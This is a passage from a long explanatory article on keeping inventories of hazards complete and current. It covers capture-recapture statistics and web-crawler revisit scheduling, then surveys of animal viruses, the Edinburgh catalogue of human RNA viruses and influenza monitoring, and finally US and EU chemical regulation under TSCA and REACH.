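The percentage can mislead in the other direction too. In the earlier example, a builder adds 500 asteroids a year to a natural population that astronomers have already catalogued. If astronomers keep searching and find 5% of the unknown asteroids each year, the number of unknowns levels off at 500 / 0.05 = 10,000, when finds match arrivals. After fifty years the catalogue would be about 82% complete, compared with 50% if they had stopped searching. After many centuries it would be close to 100% complete because the known asteroids accumulate, but there would still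 be 10,000 unknown ones, which is the number that matters to someone worried about an impact.

### Entries that go out of date

A list can include a member and still describe it wrongly. Suppose each member changes at a rate *c* and staff re-check each entry at a rate *v*, both at random times. Let *x* be the share of entries that are current. Changes make a share cx out of date each year, and re-checks correct a share v(1 − x). The two balance when:

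x = v / (v + c)

If members change once a year on average and staff check each entry four times a year, 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the entries that stay on the list for years are current. Where members come and go quickly, a larger share of entries is recent, so somewhat more are current.

Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the same result for web crawlers, programs that revisit pages to keep a search engine's copies up to date. They also found that evenly spaced checks work better than random ones. Four evenly spaced checks a year would keep 88% of entries current, compared with 80% for random checks at the same average rate. With one check a year, the figures would be 63% and 50%. Random checks sometimes fall so close together that the second finds nothing new, and then leave a long gap.

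These formulas assume that changes come at random and independently. To test this, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed about every ten days, the intervals between changes closely matched the prediction. The daily visits could not show how often a page changed within a day, because a crawler learns only whether a page differs from the last visit (*Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling*, 2020). Similarly, an inspector who checks a product once a year would record at most one change a year, even if the maker altered it every month.

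Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking every item equally often always keeps more entries current than checking items in proportion to how often they change. The best schedule differs from both. In their example, five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and there is time for five checks a day in total. The best schedule checks each of the first four items between 1.14 and 1.36 times a day and never checks the fastest-changing one, because a check would keep that entry accurate for only a few hours. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) likewise reports that the optimal policy may often ignore pages that change too frequently.

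This could be terrible advice for hazards, since the fastest-changing hazard may be the one that most needs watching. The result assumes that every entry is equally important and that all that matters is how many are current. When Cho and Garcia-Molina instead minimised how long entries had been out of date, the fastest-changing item got the most checks, although only slightly more than the others.

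Re-checking known hazards also takes time away from searching for new ones. *LiveRank* (2016) describes how a continuous web crawler has to balance fetching new pages, which increases coverage, against refreshing old ones. An agency with a fixed staff faces the same choice. If its list is 95% complete and 80% of the entries are current, the list correctly describes only 76% of the hazards.

### Counting a population that keeps changing

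Ecologists who run several surveys instead of two can estimate a total from more than a single ratio, because each known animal's record shows how often the surveys missed it. Suppose each of ten surveys catches 10% of the animals present. An animal then has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of escaping all ten. If the surveys caught 260 different animals, these are about 65% of the total, so the total is about 400.

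This reasoning assumes a closed population. In an open one, an animal may be missing from a survey because it had not yet arrived, had died, or was missed by the trappers. Kendall (1999), in *Robustness of closed capture-recapture methods to violations of the closure assumption*, found that completely random movement in and out of the study area makes an estimate less precise but does not bias it. If animals only arrive or only leave, the basic two-catch estimate is unbiased for the number of animals that were ever present, provided all are equally easy to catch at any one time. It becomes biased when each animal can both enter once and leave once during the study.

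Take the same 400 animals as in the earlier examples, with 100 marked and a second catch of 80.

- If 100 animals leave before the second catch, including 25 marked ones, then 75 of the remaining 300 have marks. The catch contains about 20 of them, and the estimate is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400. That was right at the start but is too high by the time of the second catch.
- If 100 animals leave and 100 others arrive, 75 of the 400 present have marks. The catch contains about 15 of them, and the estimate is 100 × 80 / 15 = 533. There were never 533 animals, even counting everyone who came or went.

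In the second example, the catch still gives the correct share of marked animals, since 15 of 80 is 19%, the same as 75 of the 400 present. The mistake is assuming that all 100 marked animals are still there. An inspector who samples a generated population can likewise estimate a list's current completeness from the share of finds already on it, if all members are equally easy to find. But to estimate the population's size, the inspector must also know how many of the listed members still exist.

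The Jolly-Seber model, which two statisticians derived independently in 1965, uses later catches to estimate how many marked animals were still alive at the second catch. *Capture-Recapture Models* (Pollock, 1981) explains how it works. Suppose researchers mark and release all 80 animals from the second catch, 15 of which already had marks from the first, and 20 of the 80 turn up in later surveys, a recovery rate of 25%. Another 15 animals from the first catch, which the second catch missed, also turn up later. If the missed animals are just as easy to recover, 15 / 0.25 = 60 of them were alive at the second catch. Adding the 15 marked animals in that catch gives 75 surviving marked animals, and an estimated population of 80 × 75 / 15 = 400.

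The model also gives the survival rate, since 75 of the 100 animals marked at first were still there. With population estimates from two successive surveys, researchers can find the number of newcomers by subtracting the expected survivors of the earlier population from the later total.

Montana State University's *Jolly-Seber models*, a set of course notes, gives an example with six surveys of an animal population between June and December. The estimated population barely changed between the third survey and the fourth, going from 59 to 62. But 21 of the 62 had arrived in between, so about 18 of the original 59 had gone. A list of the animals present at the third survey would have missed a third of the population five weeks later.

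The notes give no population estimate for the first or last survey. No animals are marked before the first survey. After the last, no later catches can reveal which marked animals were alive but missed. The most recent estimate is therefore for the second-to-last survey, so the model can't show how complete a list is today.

Combining the two methods avoids this problem. *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* (Fewster, 2015) describes a "robust design" in which researchers might trap on 20 consecutive days each year. They treat the population as closed during those 20 days to estimate each year's total, and as open between years to estimate survival and arrivals. Each survey has to be short compared with the time members stay in the population. For the invented class above, where members last a year on average, about 5% would leave during a 20-day survey.

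Surveys cannot detect members that arrive and disappear between them. Fewster points out that open-population models therefore leave out animals that are born and die between surveys. If members live one year on average and there is one brief survey a year, about 37% of newcomers would be gone before the next survey.

These calculations can also count kinds of things instead of individual animals. In *Estimating Taxonomic Diversity, Extinction Rates and Speciation Rates from Fossil Data*, Nichols and Pollock treat each layer of rock as a survey and each group of related species as one animal, which arrives when it evolves and leaves when it dies out. A group may have existed when a layer formed even if no one has found its fossils there, but researchers had usually assumed that a missing group did not exist at that time. The same method could in principle estimate how many virus strains or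 product lines are in circulation, if surveyors can tell them apart.

Researchers can test whether a population is closed, but Pollock warns that such tests often miss real arrivals and departures and have difficulty distinguishing them from differences in how easy animals are to catch. It is safer to judge whether an inventory of hazards is closed from what is known about the hazards, such as how long they last and how often people create new ones.

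### Unequal danger, unequal visibility and concealment

The completeness formula assumes that all members are alike, which is rarely true of real populations. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 members in the mostly registered class are far more dangerous than the rest. If makers register them as often as the others, about one of the 20 is unknown. If makers register only half of them, four or five are unknown, but overall completeness stays at about 95%, so a regulator who looked only at that percentage would not notice the difference.

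Unequal visibility lowers the maximum completeness an inventory can reach. In the growing class without registration, a search rate of 2 for every member gives 54% completeness. If searchers find half of the members at a rate of 3.9 and the other half at 0.1, the average rate is still 2. But completeness drops to 38%, because the extra finds in the easy half don't make up for the members missed in the hard half.

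As with the easy and hard asteroids, a check by the same searchers would overestimate completeness, putting it at about 68%. The Jolly-Seber model doesn't solve this. Pollock reports that unequal catchability can make its population estimates seriously too low, although it affects the survival estimates much less.

Statisticians estimate the size of hidden human populations by comparing independent lists, and the same method may help here. But two lists are not enough to test whether they are independent. They provide only three counts: members on the first list alone, on the second alone, and on both. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that three counts can determine at most three unknowns. The total and each list's chance of including a member are already three, so no data are left to test for independence. If inspectors use the register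 to choose where to look, their finds will overlap heavily with it, and the register will seem more complete than it is.

Deliberate concealment is worse, because people who avoid registration are likely to avoid searchers too, so *p* and *s* are low for the same members. Concealment also means that these rates are not really constant, since a stricter search may persuade some makers to register and others to hide better. The formula cannot predict which effect will be larger.

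Makers may hide some hazards so well that no search finds them, like animals that never enter a trap. Pollock says that no model can deal with such an extreme case. An authority would need other evidence, such as records of what the makers bought or testimony from people who worked for them.

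## Pathogens: species can be listed, strains keep changing

A wild virus has no maker who could register it, so an inventory of viruses depends entirely on searching. Much of the search takes place in animals, because most new human diseases come from zoonotic viruses, which jump to people from other species. Biologists could in principle list virus species much as astronomers list asteroids, but a virus can change enough in a year or two that an existing vaccine no longer works well against it.

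### The proposal to list the world's animal viruses

In 2018 an international group of scientists and officials proposed the Global Virome Project, a ten-year survey of viruses in mammals and birds. They estimated that 1.67 million viruses were still undiscovered in the 25 virus families they considered, according to Science News' *Global Virome Project is hunting for more than 1 million unknown viruses*. Between 631,000 and 827,000 of these might be able to infect people, compared with 263 viruses already found in people. The project aimed to find about 70% of the potential threats for $1.2 billion, which would be 440,000 to 580,000 viruses at $2,100 to $2,700 each.

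*Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses* (Carroll, Watson and colleagues, 2018) describes several uses the proposers expected for the list. Laboratories could identify the cause of an unexplained illness sooner. Health agencies could monitor the hunted animals that carry the riskiest viruses. Developers of a vaccine for MERS, a disease that people catch from camels, could test candidates against hundreds of related viruses and choose one that protects against many of them.

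The estimate of 1.67 million comes from studies of only two species, the Indian flying fox (a large bat) and the rhesus macaque. Researchers sample one species intensively, work out how many viruses it carries, and extrapolate to other species. An earlier study of this kind found 55 viruses in Indian flying foxes and put the total for all mammals at about 320,000 (Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes, 2021, *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*). The calculation is roughly 55 viruses for each of some 5,500 mammal species, or about 300,000.

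Multiplying like this counts a virus again for every species that carries it. In 2019 Colin Carlson and colleagues allowed for viruses that several species share, and estimated that mammals carry at least 40,878 virus species, of which 9,787 might infect people. Mollentze and Streicker (2023) report these figures in *Predicting zoonotic potential of viruses*. The Global Virome Project's estimate of possible threats is 64 to 85 times as high as Carlson's. It also includes viruses from waterfowl, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

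Nobody can therefore say even roughly how complete the existing list is. *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* (Gibb, Albery and colleagues, 2022) used a database of 1,756 viruses found in mammals. That is about 4% of Carlson's total but 0.1% of the Global Virome Project's. Estimates for asteroids wider than 140 metres differ far less.

The pace of discovery also suggests that the list is far from complete. Yearly finds of kilometre-wide asteroids fell as fewer were left to find, but Gibb and colleagues found that virus discovery was steady or accelerating up to 2018 in all eight of the best-sampled mammal groups. In three recent surveys of Australian waterbirds, about 80% of the viruses were new to science, although people had studied poultry viruses for 90 years. If known viruses are treated like marked animals in a recapture count, the existing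 list covered only about 20% of what those surveys could detect.

### What PREDICT found

The proposers had reason to think such a survey was feasible. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the University of California, Davis, had run a smaller one, called PREDICT, since 2009. By the time it ended in 2020, its teams had taken more than 500,000 samples, mostly from over 70,000 animals, and found more than 800 new viruses, some new strains of known species. Aatresh and Lipsitch (2025) give these figures in *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* Only one of the newly found species is known to cause disease in people, and researchers discovered it while helping investigate a human outbreak.

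PREDICT's purpose was to find viruses before they made anyone ill, so one in 800 is a harsh measure of its success. Some of the others may yet infect people. For example, the programme found coronaviruses related to the SARS virus that can infect human cells. It also discovered Bombali virus, a relative of Ebola virus that appears able to enter human cells, though laboratory studies suggest it poses little danger to people.

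It is fairer to count the viruses that were already known from animals before they caused outbreaks. Aatresh and Lipsitch identified 11 among the roughly 250 viruses known to infect people. The most recent was discovered in 1989, twenty years before PREDICT began. This record includes no successes from large wildlife surveys, but such surveys are still new and may yet produce some.

In 2021, USAID announced another $125 million project to detect unknown viruses. Funders have since moved away from this kind of work and ended some large projects early over biosafety concerns. Animals that carry dangerous viruses have bitten field researchers, some of whom became infected. The Global Virome Project was supposed to start in 2018. Its website, in text written after COVID-19 appeared, still presents the survey as something the project "can accomplish" for less than 0.1% of the pandemic's cost,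 which suggests that nobody has paid for the full version.

### Where critics think the argument fails

For the survey to prevent a pandemic, scientists would have to find most of the viruses, recognise the dangerous ones, keep the entries up to date and act on them before an outbreak. Critics have challenged each step.

In *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise*, Geoghegan and Holmes (2017) assume that each of the 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex life carries about ten viruses of its own. That would make 87 million viruses, of which taxonomists then recognised 4,404. This total is too high to use as an objection to the Global Virome Project, which left out plants, fish and invertebrates, whose viruses rarely matter to human health. But even by Carlson's estimate, tens of thousands of viruses remain to be found in mammals.

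Wille and colleagues argue that the existing data are too sparse and biased to predict reliably which viruses are dangerous, since researchers have mostly studied viruses that cause disease. About 90% of the fish viruses known in 2008 caused disease in fish, but by 2020 the figure was below 20% because researchers had begun to sample healthy fish. A risk-ranking tool built on PREDICT's work ranked one coronavirus 21st among threats, although scientists had only fragments of the virus's genome, all from a single study.

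Even a good test would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of Carlson's 40,878 mammal viruses could cause an epidemic, and a test classifies 90% of viruses correctly. It would flag 90 of the dangerous ones along with about 4,100 others. Laboratory experiments could narrow these down, but Mollentze and Streicker note that they are laborious and already cannot keep pace with the discovery of viruses. The two are more hopeful about computer models that estimate a virus's ability to infect people from its genome alone, because the genome is often all that is known about a new virus.

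Whether a virus spreads also depends on how its hosts live. Geoghegan and Holmes describe an influenza strain that moved from horses to dogs and spread easily in American dog shelters. It never caused a wider epidemic, probably because pet dogs don't meet enough other dogs, something no analysis of the strain's genome could have revealed.

Each species of RNA virus, the group that includes influenza, measles and the coronaviruses, contains many variants that keep changing. Wille and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to sample the same animals repeatedly, so the $1.2 billion would pay for a first version of the inventory. Mollentze and Streicker, who are more favourable to prediction, also think continued evolution may require periodic monitoring. This is the most basic objection to a finished inventory, because it would hold even if researchers found every virus and identified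 every dangerous one.

Scientists had known about Ebola virus and Zika virus for decades before the large epidemics of the 2010s. Aatresh and Lipsitch looked for evidence that finding a virus in animals leads to earlier vaccines, and found very little. Three of the 11 viruses they examined later caused notable outbreaks: monkeypox, Rift Valley fever and Zika. When they wrote, Rift Valley fever and Zika had no licensed human vaccine, and the vaccines for mpox, the disease that monkeypox virus causes, were originally developed against smallpox. Four institutions publish lists of the viruses that most need vaccines, and none of the lists includes a zoonotic virus discovered by this century's systematic surveys.

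Supporters can reply that the surveys were too small to show their value, and that a vaccine is not the only possible benefit. Aatresh and Lipsitch accept the second point and say their results do not make the surveys worthless. But they also point out that many long-known viruses still lack a vaccine because of technical difficulties or because no company expects to make money from one, and a longer list would not by itself solve that problem.

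Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018), in *Pandemics*, proposed spending the money on monitoring people for disease instead. In passages quoted in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, they accept that surveys would advance the study of virus evolution but expect them to be "of little practical value" against outbreaks. Wille and colleagues would also test animals, but only where people come into close contact with them, such as around bat roosts and in slaughterhouses and live animal markets. This would be a smaller task than a world survey, but it would have to continue indefinitely.

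### The Edinburgh catalogue

A much shorter list covers only RNA viruses that have already infected people. A research group at the University of Edinburgh has kept it since 2001. The latest edition, *A complete catalogue of human-infective RNA viruses* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), contains 239 species recognised by the end of 2024. For 147 of them, every known human case came from an animal or other non-human source. Another 32 can spread between people but have caused only outbreaks that died out, and the other 60 cause epidemics or circulate permanently in people.

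The middle group has turned out to be a useful warning list. In The Conversation's *New virus catalogue reveals which pathogens pose the greatest threat* (2026), the team's leader says it has only ever had a few dozen names. The original entries included the Zaire species of Ebola virus, chikungunya, Zika, Oropouche and mpox, all of which later caused major epidemics. This success for listing does not support a survey of wildlife, however, because every virus on the list had already infected people.

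How close the catalogue is to completion depends on whether new discoveries are becoming rarer. Edinburgh Infectious Diseases (2026) says in a press release that scientists find two to three new human viruses a year and that discovery is "ongoing rather than slowing". But in the paper itself, Zhang and colleagues write that their graph looks more like a falling rate, though they have not tested this formally.

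By their count, scientists reported 42 of the species in the 1960s (about four a year), 31 in the 2000s (about three a year) and about 30 from 2010 to 2024 (about two a year). The average for this century is about 2.5 a year, so the press release's figure is right, even though the trend appears to be downward. The most recent figures are probably a little low, because taxonomists can take several years to recognise a new species.

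Searching has increased greatly, so less searching does not explain why there are fewer finds. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Dynamics, Discovery, and Emergence of Human-Transmissible RNA Viruses*, found that twenty years of extra effort had no obvious effect on how fast scientists discovered human RNA viruses, although it greatly increased the number of known animal viruses. They think scientists may already have found most of the RNA viruses that now infect people.

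### Old viruses and new arrivals

The catalogue dates each species by its first published human case, so its rate of discovery mixes viruses that had long gone unnoticed with viruses that had just arrived. Scientists reported its first entry, yellow fever virus, in 1901, after it had been killing people for centuries. They discovered HIV-1 in 1983, only decades after it had entered people from chimpanzees. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was probably new to people when doctors in China noticed it.

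The new edition has 26 species that the 2018 edition lacked, but only 13 were entirely new finds. The others were added because taxonomists had reclassified known viruses or because the Edinburgh team had changed its rules for inclusion. The team also keeps some doubtful entries. The evidence for eight species consists of antibodies reported in a single study, and nobody has detected any of the eight in people since 2000. They may rarely infect people, or may never have infected them at all.

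Lu and colleagues studied arrivals more directly, using family trees built from virus genomes. They found 73 cases in which a line of viruses gained the ability to spread among people, over the entire evolutionary history of 52 groups of related viruses. If those groups are millions of years old, lasting arrivals are very rare. But 73 is a minimum, because the trees include only lines that survived long enough for someone to sample them. A virus that infected one village and died out would not appear in them.

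At the level of species, the viruses that infect people look closer to a fixed population than one might expect, but a species is too broad a unit to describe the danger. Taxonomists put SARS-CoV-2 in the same species as the virus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. A species list that was complete in 2019, with an accurate entry for SARS, would not have needed a new entry when SARS-CoV-2 caused the worst pandemic in a century.

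### How a listed virus changes

Viruses change in three main ways. The simplest is mutation. A virus reproduces by making an infected cell copy its genome. Most RNA viruses use copying enzymes that make frequent mistakes and do not correct them. Most of these mistakes harm the virus or make no difference, but a few help it infect cells or escape the immune system, and the viruses that carry them spread.

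Recombination requires two related viruses to be in the same cell. If the copying enzyme switches from one genome to the other partway through, it produces a single genome with a section from each parent. The new virus can acquire in one step a combination of changes that might take years to arise through separate mutations.

Reassortment occurs in viruses whose genomes come in separate pieces, such as influenza A, which has eight. When two strains infect the same cell, each new virus particle can take each piece from either parent, which allows 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Two of these match the parents, so a single infected animal could in principle produce 254 new ones. Most of them would spread poorly or not at all. The H1N1 virus that caused the 2009 pandemic arose through reassortment and carried pieces from pig, bird and human strains.

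That virus emerged from pigs in Mexico, which earlier maps of likely hotspots for new diseases had shown as low-risk. Yet the species, *Influenza A virus*, had been known for more than 70 years. The Edinburgh catalogue gives all influenza A viruses a single entry, although the H1N1 and H3N2 subtypes spread easily among people, people almost always catch H5N1 and H7N9 from birds, and other subtypes do not infect people. The catalogue rates each species by the highest level of danger any of its subtypes has reached, so the entry would not change if H5N1 began to spread among people.

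### Choosing an influenza vaccine twice a year

Because the species name is so uninformative, health authorities monitor influenza year-round. Clinics take samples from patients, and national laboratories in more than a hundred countries identify the strains. These laboratories send selected viruses to a smaller group of reference centres, which test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still block circulating viruses. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the network.

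Twice a year, WHO brings experts together to recommend which strains the next influenza vaccines should contain. They meet in February for the following northern winter and in September for the following southern one. They meet this early because manufacturers need about six months to produce the vaccine. Even if the experts choose the best strains, the virus has time to change before most people are vaccinated.

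The longer the delay between choosing a vaccine strain and using the vaccine, the more likely it is that another strain has become dominant. If a new strain replaced the dominant one at random, on average once every two years, the chance that a strain chosen in February would still be dominant 11 months later, in January, would be e^(−11/24), or about 63%. If manufacturers could cut the delay to three months, the chance would be 88%. These figures are only illustrative, because influenza does not change at a constant rate and an old vaccine often gives some protection against a new strain. In the northern winter of 2014–15, most circulating H3N2 viruses had changed since experts chose the vaccine strain, and the vaccine gave little protection against them.

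The network also detects when a strain disappears. Until recently, many influenza vaccines contained four strains, one of them from a lineage called B/Yamagata. Laboratories have not confirmed a natural infection with that lineage since March 2020, and WHO's experts now advise leaving it out. They could be confident only because laboratories had kept testing for it. Nobody can tell whether the eight doubtful viruses in the Edinburgh catalogue have disappeared, because hardly anyone tests for them.

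This monitoring has also made influenza somewhat more predictable. Geoghegan and Holmes, who doubt that anyone can predict the next new virus, accept that researchers have had some success in forecasting short-term changes in human influenza. Researchers know that these changes are driven mainly by people's immunity to earlier strains, and they have long records to learn from. But learning this much about one virus takes enormous effort. About 97% of scientific papers on the family of viruses that includes influenza are about just two species, influenza A and B. No government could watch tens of thousands of animal viruses so closely. By the formula for ageing entries, if a virus changes once a year and laboratories check it twice a year, its entry is current two-thirds of the time. If the laboratories have to spread those two checks over ten such viruses, each entry is current only about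 a sixth of the time.

### From lists of viruses to lists of families

One response is to prepare for groups of viruses instead of single ones. WHO's earlier lists of research priorities named particular diseases, such as Ebola and MERS, along with "Disease X", which stood for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. In 2024 WHO reorganised the list by virus family. For many families it also proposed "prototype" pathogens, which scientists can study to learn how to make vaccines and treatments for the rest of the family.

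A list of virus families stays current longer than a list of species. The 239 species in the Edinburgh catalogue belong to 23 families. The new edition has two families that the 2018 edition lacked, but both came from reclassifying known viruses, and none of the 13 newly discovered species needed a new family. Lu and colleagues found that scientists had identified half of the relevant families by the late 1970s, about twenty years before they had identified half of the individual viruses.

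The best argument for this approach is that COVID-19 vaccine developers could move quickly in 2020 because they had spent years studying the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. But 10 of the 26 virus families known to infect people have no approved human vaccine against any member, according to Aatresh and Lipsitch. Even decades of work on a single well-known virus may not produce a vaccine, as with HIV. An entry for a whole family also gives no warning of which member will cause the next outbreak, or when, so health authorities need another system for that.

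### Reporting events instead of pathogens

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, require governments to notify WHO of an unusual outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Governments must do this within 24 hours of making that assessment. For a few diseases, including smallpox and human influenza caused by a new subtype, they must report even a single case.

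Under this rule, nobody has to identify the pathogen first. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia is reportable whether its cause is a listed virus, a new strain of one or an unknown pathogen. The rule also covers known viruses that appear in unexpected places, and these cause most emergencies. Aatresh and Lipsitch list seven international health emergencies that WHO declared between 2009 and 2022. Two involved a new virus or strain (H1N1 influenza in 2009 and COVID-19), and the other five were outbreaks of Ebola (twice), polio, Zika and mpox.

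Notification works only if someone notices the event. The 24-hour limit starts when officials have assessed an outbreak, which may be long after the first person fell ill. Two outbreaks in 2026, one of Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship and one of Bundibugyo ebolavirus in central Africa, went undetected for weeks. When investigators studied a 1998 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they found local records of more than 50 earlier cases of what was probably the same disease. Villagers and health workers had already named it after the mining town of Durba, but nobody had reported it internationally.

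A government may hesitate to report an outbreak that could reduce its trade and tourism. WHO can use unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, which makes an outbreak harder to hide. But it cannot send inspectors without the country's consent.

### Pathogens altered in laboratories

Researchers sometimes change a pathogen deliberately, for example to learn which mutations would let it infect a new host. Governments can regulate this work, though they can't regulate how wild viruses mutate. The rules usually cover the laboratories and a list of dangerous pathogens, not every altered strain. Laboratories are far easier to count than strains, because they stay in one place and seldom open or close.

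The United States keeps a list of pathogens and toxins called select agents. A laboratory must register with the federal government before it may hold one, and it must report any theft, loss or accidental release. The government can refuse to register a laboratory, so registration is in practice a form of licensing. Officials review the list at least every two years, since an agent may become more or less of a concern as science and medicine advance.

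A list of named pathogens does not cover every danger, because a researcher might start with an unlisted virus and make it more harmful. US policy has therefore also restricted experiments based on what they could produce, mainly through conditions on federal research grants. In May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that could make a pathogen significantly more dangerous to people, until officials had written a stricter policy. The order also asked officials for a plan to deal with research that receives no federal money, which grant conditions do not cover.

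## Chemicals and new drugs: inventories that became notification systems

Unlike wild viruses, industrial chemicals have manufacturers, and the United States has required these companies to report new chemicals in advance for almost fifty years. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiled an inventory of the chemicals that companies were already making or importing, and published it in 1979. Anyone who wants to make or import a chemical not on the inventory must notify EPA at least 90 days before starting, as the compliance company J. J. Keller explains.

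The inventory held 86,862 chemicals in mid-2025 (EPA's *Now Available*, 2025), up from 86,685 two and a half years earlier (EPA's *Now Available*, 2023). That is a net increase of about 70 a year, or less than 0.1%, which is surprisingly slow given that industry keeps inventing new chemicals.

One reason is that many new chemicals never join the inventory. Pesticides, medicines and food additives come under other laws. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can also apply for an exemption from the full review, and exempted chemicals stay off the inventory, though EPA has them on file. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows that the agency granted more than 2,000 exemptions between June 2016 and August 2025. In the same period, companies sent 1,451 notices that they had begun making or importing a new chemical after a full review.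 Each exemption applies to one company, so several may cover the same chemical, but the inventory clearly omits a large share of new chemicals.

Only 42,578 of the chemicals on the list, or 49%, are known to be in use. EPA's *TSCA Inventory Notification (Active-Inactive) Rule* required companies to report which chemicals they had handled in the ten years up to June 2016. Before companies filed these reports, nobody could tell from the inventory how many chemicals were on the American market.

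### How a notice became a licence

For the system's first forty years, a company could start producing a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency intervened. EPA made a formal judgement of risk in only about 20% of cases and dropped the rest from review, which left those companies free to sell.

Congress changed this in 2016 with support from both parties. EPA must now reach a finding on every notice before production can begin, which turned notification into a form of licensing. EPA estimated that the change made its workload about five times as large.

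Outright refusals are rare. From June 2016 to August 2025, EPA completed 2,321 cases. It allowed 34% of the chemicals without restrictions and 45% with them, and companies withdrew their notices for another 20%. It blocked only 23, and a federal court later cancelled nine of those orders. Some of the withdrawals may have been refusals in practice, since a company that expects a bad result can withdraw its notice.

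A 2023 report by Congress's auditors found that EPA met the 90-day review deadline less than 10% of the time, according to The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*. At the start of August 2025, 427 notices were open, while companies had filed 192 in the last full fiscal year. If the queue held steady at that rate of filing, the average wait would be roughly 427 / 192, or 2.2 years. If every review took 90 days, only about 47 notices would be open. EPA was not responsible for all of the delay, since 133 of the 427 notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

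Industry blames the wording of the law. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Richard Engler, a chemist who spoke for a coalition of chemical companies, said that vague terms such as "may present unreasonable risk" had led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals since 2016. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports his testimony. EPA's figures support him for recent years but not for the whole period:

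| EPA's decision | Fiscal 2019–2020 | Fiscal 2022 to August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed without restrictions | 444 | 119 |
| Allowed with restrictions | 171 | 388 |
| Blocked | 3 | 10 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 103 | 117 |

Congress did not amend these terms between the two periods. The mix of chemicals may have changed, but much of the difference probably comes from how officials in different administrations interpreted the terms.

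Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told the same hearing that parts of the Senate's draft bill could stop the agency from getting the data it needs. She also said that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year. According to The New Lede, the draft would also change one test from "will not present" an unreasonable risk to "is not likely to present" one. EPA now applies the stricter test when it grants exemptions, but it already uses the looser one to clear a chemical after a full review. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (Marrapese, 2026) describes a broader draft that the House of Representatives had published in January.

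Neither draft had become law by mid-November 2026. Congress put off changing the law as the midterm elections approached, and extended EPA's power to charge companies for reviews only until 11 December (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala thinks the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees but is unlikely to change much else (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

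### The chemicals that were there first

The 1976 law let companies keep selling chemicals already on the market without testing them. EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to a lot of it, and often it could not show the danger without the tests.

The 2016 reform made it easier for EPA to order tests and required it to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority, with at least 20 evaluations under way at a time. Each takes about three years, so the required minimum is about seven a year. At that pace, EPA would need more than 6,000 years to evaluate all 42,578 active chemicals. Most probably don't need a full evaluation, but even if only 1% did, the work would take more than sixty years.

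When EPA evaluates a chemical and finds an unreasonable risk, it must then write a rule to address the risk and defend that rule in court. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and Morrow, 2026), from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that in mid-2026 the agency still had to propose rules for fourteen chemicals and finish rules for three more. The firm also reports that EPA had not ordered a company to test a chemical under the law's main testing provision since October 2024.

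In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent found in some paint strippers, and the finding of risk behind it. The court held that EPA had made legal errors and lacked substantial evidence. Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For October 2026* (2026) calls this the most influential decision on the law since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, the 1991 case in which the same court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos. Both substances had been on the inventory from the beginning and their dangers were well known, but listing them did little to settle what the government could do about them.

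### Europe's rule on missing data

The European Union deals with missing data differently. Under REACH, a regulation in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties and hazards. Larger tonnages require more data. The company may not sell the substance without a registration, a principle usually summarised as "no data, no market".

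REACH applied this rule to old substances as well as new ones, with deadlines spread over about a decade. Suppose a company sells five tonnes a year of a solvent that nobody has tested. In the United States, it may keep selling the solvent unless EPA singles it out and justifies a rule, which is harder to do without data. In the EU, the company had to supply the data by the deadline or stop selling.

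A register with an entry fee should also have fewer of the inactive entries that make up half of the American list, because companies have little reason to pay the fee and testing costs for a chemical they do not sell.

REACH requires companies to produce data on their substances, but European authorities still have to show that an ordinary substance poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. Companies must obtain specific permission and justify continued use only for a shorter list of substances of very high concern. They write their own registration files, and the agency has repeatedly found gaps in the ones it checks. Substances below one tonne a year and most polymers are exempt from registration.

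### What happened when researchers merged the lists

Each of these inventories covers one market. In *Toward a Global Understanding of Chemical Pollution*, Zhanyun Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to count the chemicals on the market worldwide by combining 22 inventories from 19 countries and regions. They matched entries by registry number, a code the Chemical Abstracts Service gives to each substance so that different names for it lead to the same record. They then removed duplicates and checked the merged list (ChemistryViews, *Understanding Chemical Pollution Across Regions*).

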